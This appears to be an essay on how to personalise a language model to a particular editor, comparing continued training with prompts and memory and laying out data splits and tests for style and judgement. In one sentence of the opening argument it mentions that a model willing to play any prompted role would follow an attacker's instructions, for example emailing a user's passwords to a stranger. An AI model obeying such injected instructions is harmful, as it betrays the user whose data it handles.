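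There are several arguments against prompting a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. Post-training gives every user the same assistant, fitted to average preferences. On Gwern's account, a prompt mostly helps the model locate a solution it already learned in pretraining, so it works badly for a person unlike anyone in the training data. An hour spent correcting a frozen model also doesn't prevent the same mistake next month. A model that will play any role its prompt describes will also follow an attacker's instructions, while for a model trained to be one particular person, emailing that person's passwords to a stranger would be out of character.

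Gwern's remedy is to keep training the model on the user's text as it arrives, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Mixing in a small share of older, general data, perhaps 5%, would protect the model's other abilities. The model would also ask the user questions when it was unsure and train on the answers. This resembles DAgger with an expert who is always available. Gwern argues that it takes surprisingly little information to describe how people differ, so a few well-chosen questions could be more useful than millions of words of ordinary writing. The model could choose them by writing several possible answers to each candidate question, then asking the question whose answer it can't predict.

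The main evidence is Gwern's personal experience. Gwern finds that GPT-5.5 Pro imitates Gwern's writing worse than GPT-3 did in 2020, even though far more of that writing is now available. Gwern also finds that putting 100,000 tokens of it in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. This is hard to reconcile with TICL's success, but student essays are probably easier to imitate than writing as distinctive as Gwern's.

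Two of Gwern's own observations also weaken the case. First, a model often learns less from fine-tuning on a document than from having it in the prompt, because it memorises the text without connecting it to anything else. Gwern's proposed remedy is to add paraphrases, questions and commentary to the training data. Second, prompted models now write much better fiction if they brainstorm, criticise and revise at length, so some of what looks like a limit of frozen weights may come from doing too little of this.

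In summer 2026 Gwern began exploring a prototype that could help settle the matter. The model would have fewer than 100 billion weights, train on about a gigabyte of chat logs, essays and comments, and be tested on recent comments kept out of training. The long-term goal is one to three publishable essays a day, up from less than one a month now. If our editor has 200 texts of 1,000 words each, they come to only about 1.2 megabytes, so even a clear success with a gigabyte would be weak evidence that the method works for the editor.

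### The case for prompts and memory

Cho and colleagues give practical reasons for personalising a model without changing its weights. Most people won't supply large amounts of personal text, because of the effort or privacy concerns. The best models are often available only through services that don't let customers train them, and a separate set of weights for every user is hard to maintain. OpenAI likewise presents custom instructions and memory as two simple ways to personalise ChatGPT, and elsewhere tells users that such tools can make ChatGPT sound like them.

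A commenter on *Personalization Requires Data*, a LessWrong post, asks why anyone needs more than a brief custom prompt, arguing that more personal material would clutter the context and encourage flattery. In reply, someone points out that some software engineers want a model to share their taste closely, and that this is still difficult to achieve.

Gwern accepts that prompts work well for most users, but thinks those users don't know they could ask for more. One reader who replied to *Guardian Angels* objected to the goal itself. This reader had seen the worst breakdowns in models that leaned towards simulating humans, and recommended giving people and their AI systems shared incentives instead of building digital twins.

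Cho and colleagues make the stronger case for someone who wants emails in a familiar tone. But their experiments don't cover a person's decisions, and neither do Gwern's examples of failed imitation, which are mostly about prose. The question is still open for our editor, but the developer can easily test it by comparing a prompted model with a trained one on the same drafts.

### What products do

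Consumer products mostly personalize through prompts, stored notes and connected documents. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users can now choose whether a temporary chat draws on their memory and custom instructions. Our editor could run the same draft with and without them to see what they contribute. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a feature that suggests the user's next message, but it uses the current conversation rather than a lasting model of the user.

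In September 2026 a ChatGPT feature called Writing Style appeared for some users. Stuff reported that its setup screen offers to "write in your voice by referencing examples from your connected apps". This wording suggests that ChatGPT looks up samples and puts them in the prompt, without training on them. dev.ua's *ChatGPT will be able to mimic the user's style through connected applications* lists Slack, Google Drive, Notion and Gmail as sources of examples. *OpenAI Introduces Writing Styles Feature To Help ChatGPT Mimic Users’ Writing* (Srivastava, 2026) treated the feature as a launch, but Stuff described it as a test, and OpenAI's release notes through 30 October don't list it.

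In November 2026, Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. The startup, First Person Labs, was then seven months old and betting that models could become more personal than these memory features make them.

### Dividing 200 edited texts

Suppose our editor now has 200 drafts with their edited versions, 20 on each of ten topics. Before training starts, the developer should decide which texts to train on and which to keep for testing. Drafts by the same writer about the same event should go in the same set, or the training set may contain a near copy of a test text.

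| Texts | Topics | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Eight familiar topics | Examples for the prompt or for SFT |
| 20 | The same eight | Choosing prompts, settings and checkpoints |
| 30 | The same eight | Building and checking a reward |
| 20 | The same eight, most recent texts | Testing before and after RL |
| 20 | One new topic | Testing before and after RL |
| 20 | Another new topic | Sealed until the underlying model changes |

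The two new topics should require different work from the editor than the other topics do. If the training texts include gardening, cookery is a weak test and monetary policy is a stronger one. RL will need several hundred more drafts. Nobody has to correct these, but none should cover the two new topics.

Thirty texts are too few to train a reward model, but they can provide material for a judge, a reward model that works from a prompt. The SFT model writes four versions of each draft, and the editor explains what is wrong with each, which takes ten hours at five minutes a version. The developer puts the critiques of 20 drafts into the judge's prompt and uses those of the other ten to check its verdicts. Prompted judges did much worse than fine-tuned ones in Ye and Benton's experiments, so any RL run against this one should be short. The developer should also reserve some of the editor's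 time to critique what the model writes during RL.

Recording a reason for every comma would waste the editor's time. The useful reasons are those that nobody could work out from the two versions:

- **Outside facts.** The editor knew something that wasn't in the draft.
- **Constraints.** The page had room for only 600 words, or a lawyer objected. The editor might have kept the passage otherwise.
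- **Trade-offs.** The anecdote was charming, but it delayed the argument by a paragraph.
- **Close calls.** The editor nearly chose differently and would accept either version.

The editor should also note important passages they chose not to change, because an unchanged sentence doesn't show whether they considered it carefully or barely read it. It is best to write all of this down during the edit, because the editor may later forget the real reason for a decision and give one that sounds better.

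### Testing style and judgement separately

To test judgement, a colleague reads only the test drafts and marks about five decisions in each, such as whether to keep an anecdote, move a paragraph or query a claim. Because the colleague hasn't seen the edits, the list will include passages the editor didn't touch. The developer then records what the editor and the model each chose, ignoring the wording. Asking the model what it would cut is easier, but its answer may not match what it does in an edit.

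The style test does the reverse by giving the model a list of the editor's decisions to carry out. Colleagues then try to tell the model's version from the editor's. Because both versions keep and cut the same material, colleagues can distinguish them only by the writing.

The developer should run both tests on the original model with the 90 training texts in its prompt, on the adapter, and on the model after RL, and compare the results. For the judgement test, a further baseline is the score from always making the editor's most common choice. The editor should also redo some of the test drafts a few months later, and their agreement with their earlier choices gives a ceiling for the model's score.

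The 40 test texts available before the underlying model changes contain about 200 decisions. Suppose the model matches the editor on 160 of them before RL and 144 afterwards. The developer should look at the decisions that changed. If 30 went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, the net loss is 16, while the typical difference from chance among 44 changes is about 7. That is fairly strong evidence of harm, though weaker than it looks, because decisions in the same text aren't independent. A net loss of five or six would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

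If judgement falls while style holds, the likely culprit is the reward, and the developer can return to the model from before RL.

### Errors, changes of mind and recycled text

A model that copies the editor will also copy the editor's mistakes. Before training, the editor should reread the 90 examples and fix clear mistakes, such as a misread sentence or a typo introduced while editing. The editor should keep odd choices that they would still defend.

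Past edits are also an imperfect standard for a model that is supposed to improve on them. Gwern wants output that makes the user think "that is what I would have said—but better", but scoring the model on how often it matches past edits counts every improvement as an error. Where the model's choice differs from the editor's past choice, the developer could describe both in equally plain language and ask the editor which is right, without revealing which is the model's.

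The editor's views may change too. Suppose the editor cut 70% of opening anecdotes in the 150 oldest texts but only 30% in the 50 newest. A model that copies the overall rate will cut 60%, twice the editor's current rate. Dating every example lets the developer detect the change and give recent texts more weight. Gwern's answer to changing values is to keep asking the user, and to accept some drift if it stays slow enough not to matter within a lifetime. But months of reading the model's suggestions may also change the user's answers. To keep an independent record, the editor should continue to edit some drafts before seeing the model's version.

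Gwern also plans to train on answers that the model wrote and the user then approved or corrected. Roe and colleagues found that repeated SFT on a model's own text rarely exaggerates a trait, but their experiments had no person approving the text. A person may approve the model's unwanted habits without noticing them. Suppose the model cuts 60% of anecdotes, an editor working alone would cut 30%, and the editor notices and reverses only half of the unwanted cuts. The approved edits would then cut 45% of anecdotes, and so would a new model trained on them. If the editor again missed half of the unwanted cuts, the rate in the next round of approved edits would be 37.5%.

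So even careless checking moves the model towards the editor, as long as the editor corrects some of its mistakes. If the editor approves everything, the rate stays at 60%. The greater danger is in testing, because a developer who mistook the first batch of approved edits for the editor's own work would conclude that 45% was the correct rate. Every text needs a label that shows whether the editor wrote, corrected or approved it. Only edits made without the model's help belong in the test sets.

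### Replacing the underlying model

A person will probably still want a personal model after the general model it was built on has been replaced. An adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so a new model needs a new adapter. Prompts are easier to move, but the last row of the TICL table shows that they may not work as well on a different model. GPT-4o had a win rate of 18.3% with Claude's finished prompt, lower than its 21% with plain examples. The prompt contained warnings about Claude's mistakes, which were different from GPT-4o's.

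Products also change, so the editor should keep the drafts, edits, reasons and critiques in ordinary files that don't depend on any one company. For example, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it plans to retire custom GPTs, which let users save instructions for a particular purpose, and to offer a way to move them to plugins. Gwern recommends something similar to the editor's files, a log that users add to but never cut, and from which they can train each new model afresh.

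When a new model becomes available, the developer should first give it the 90 examples in a prompt and run both tests on the sealed topic. The developer should also run these tests on the old personal model, since its earlier scores came from different drafts. If the new model does as well with the prompt alone, the editor no longer needs an adapter. If it matches the style but makes worse cuts, the developer has a reason to retrain, but should first collect new critiques, because the old ones describe the mistakes of a model no longer in use.
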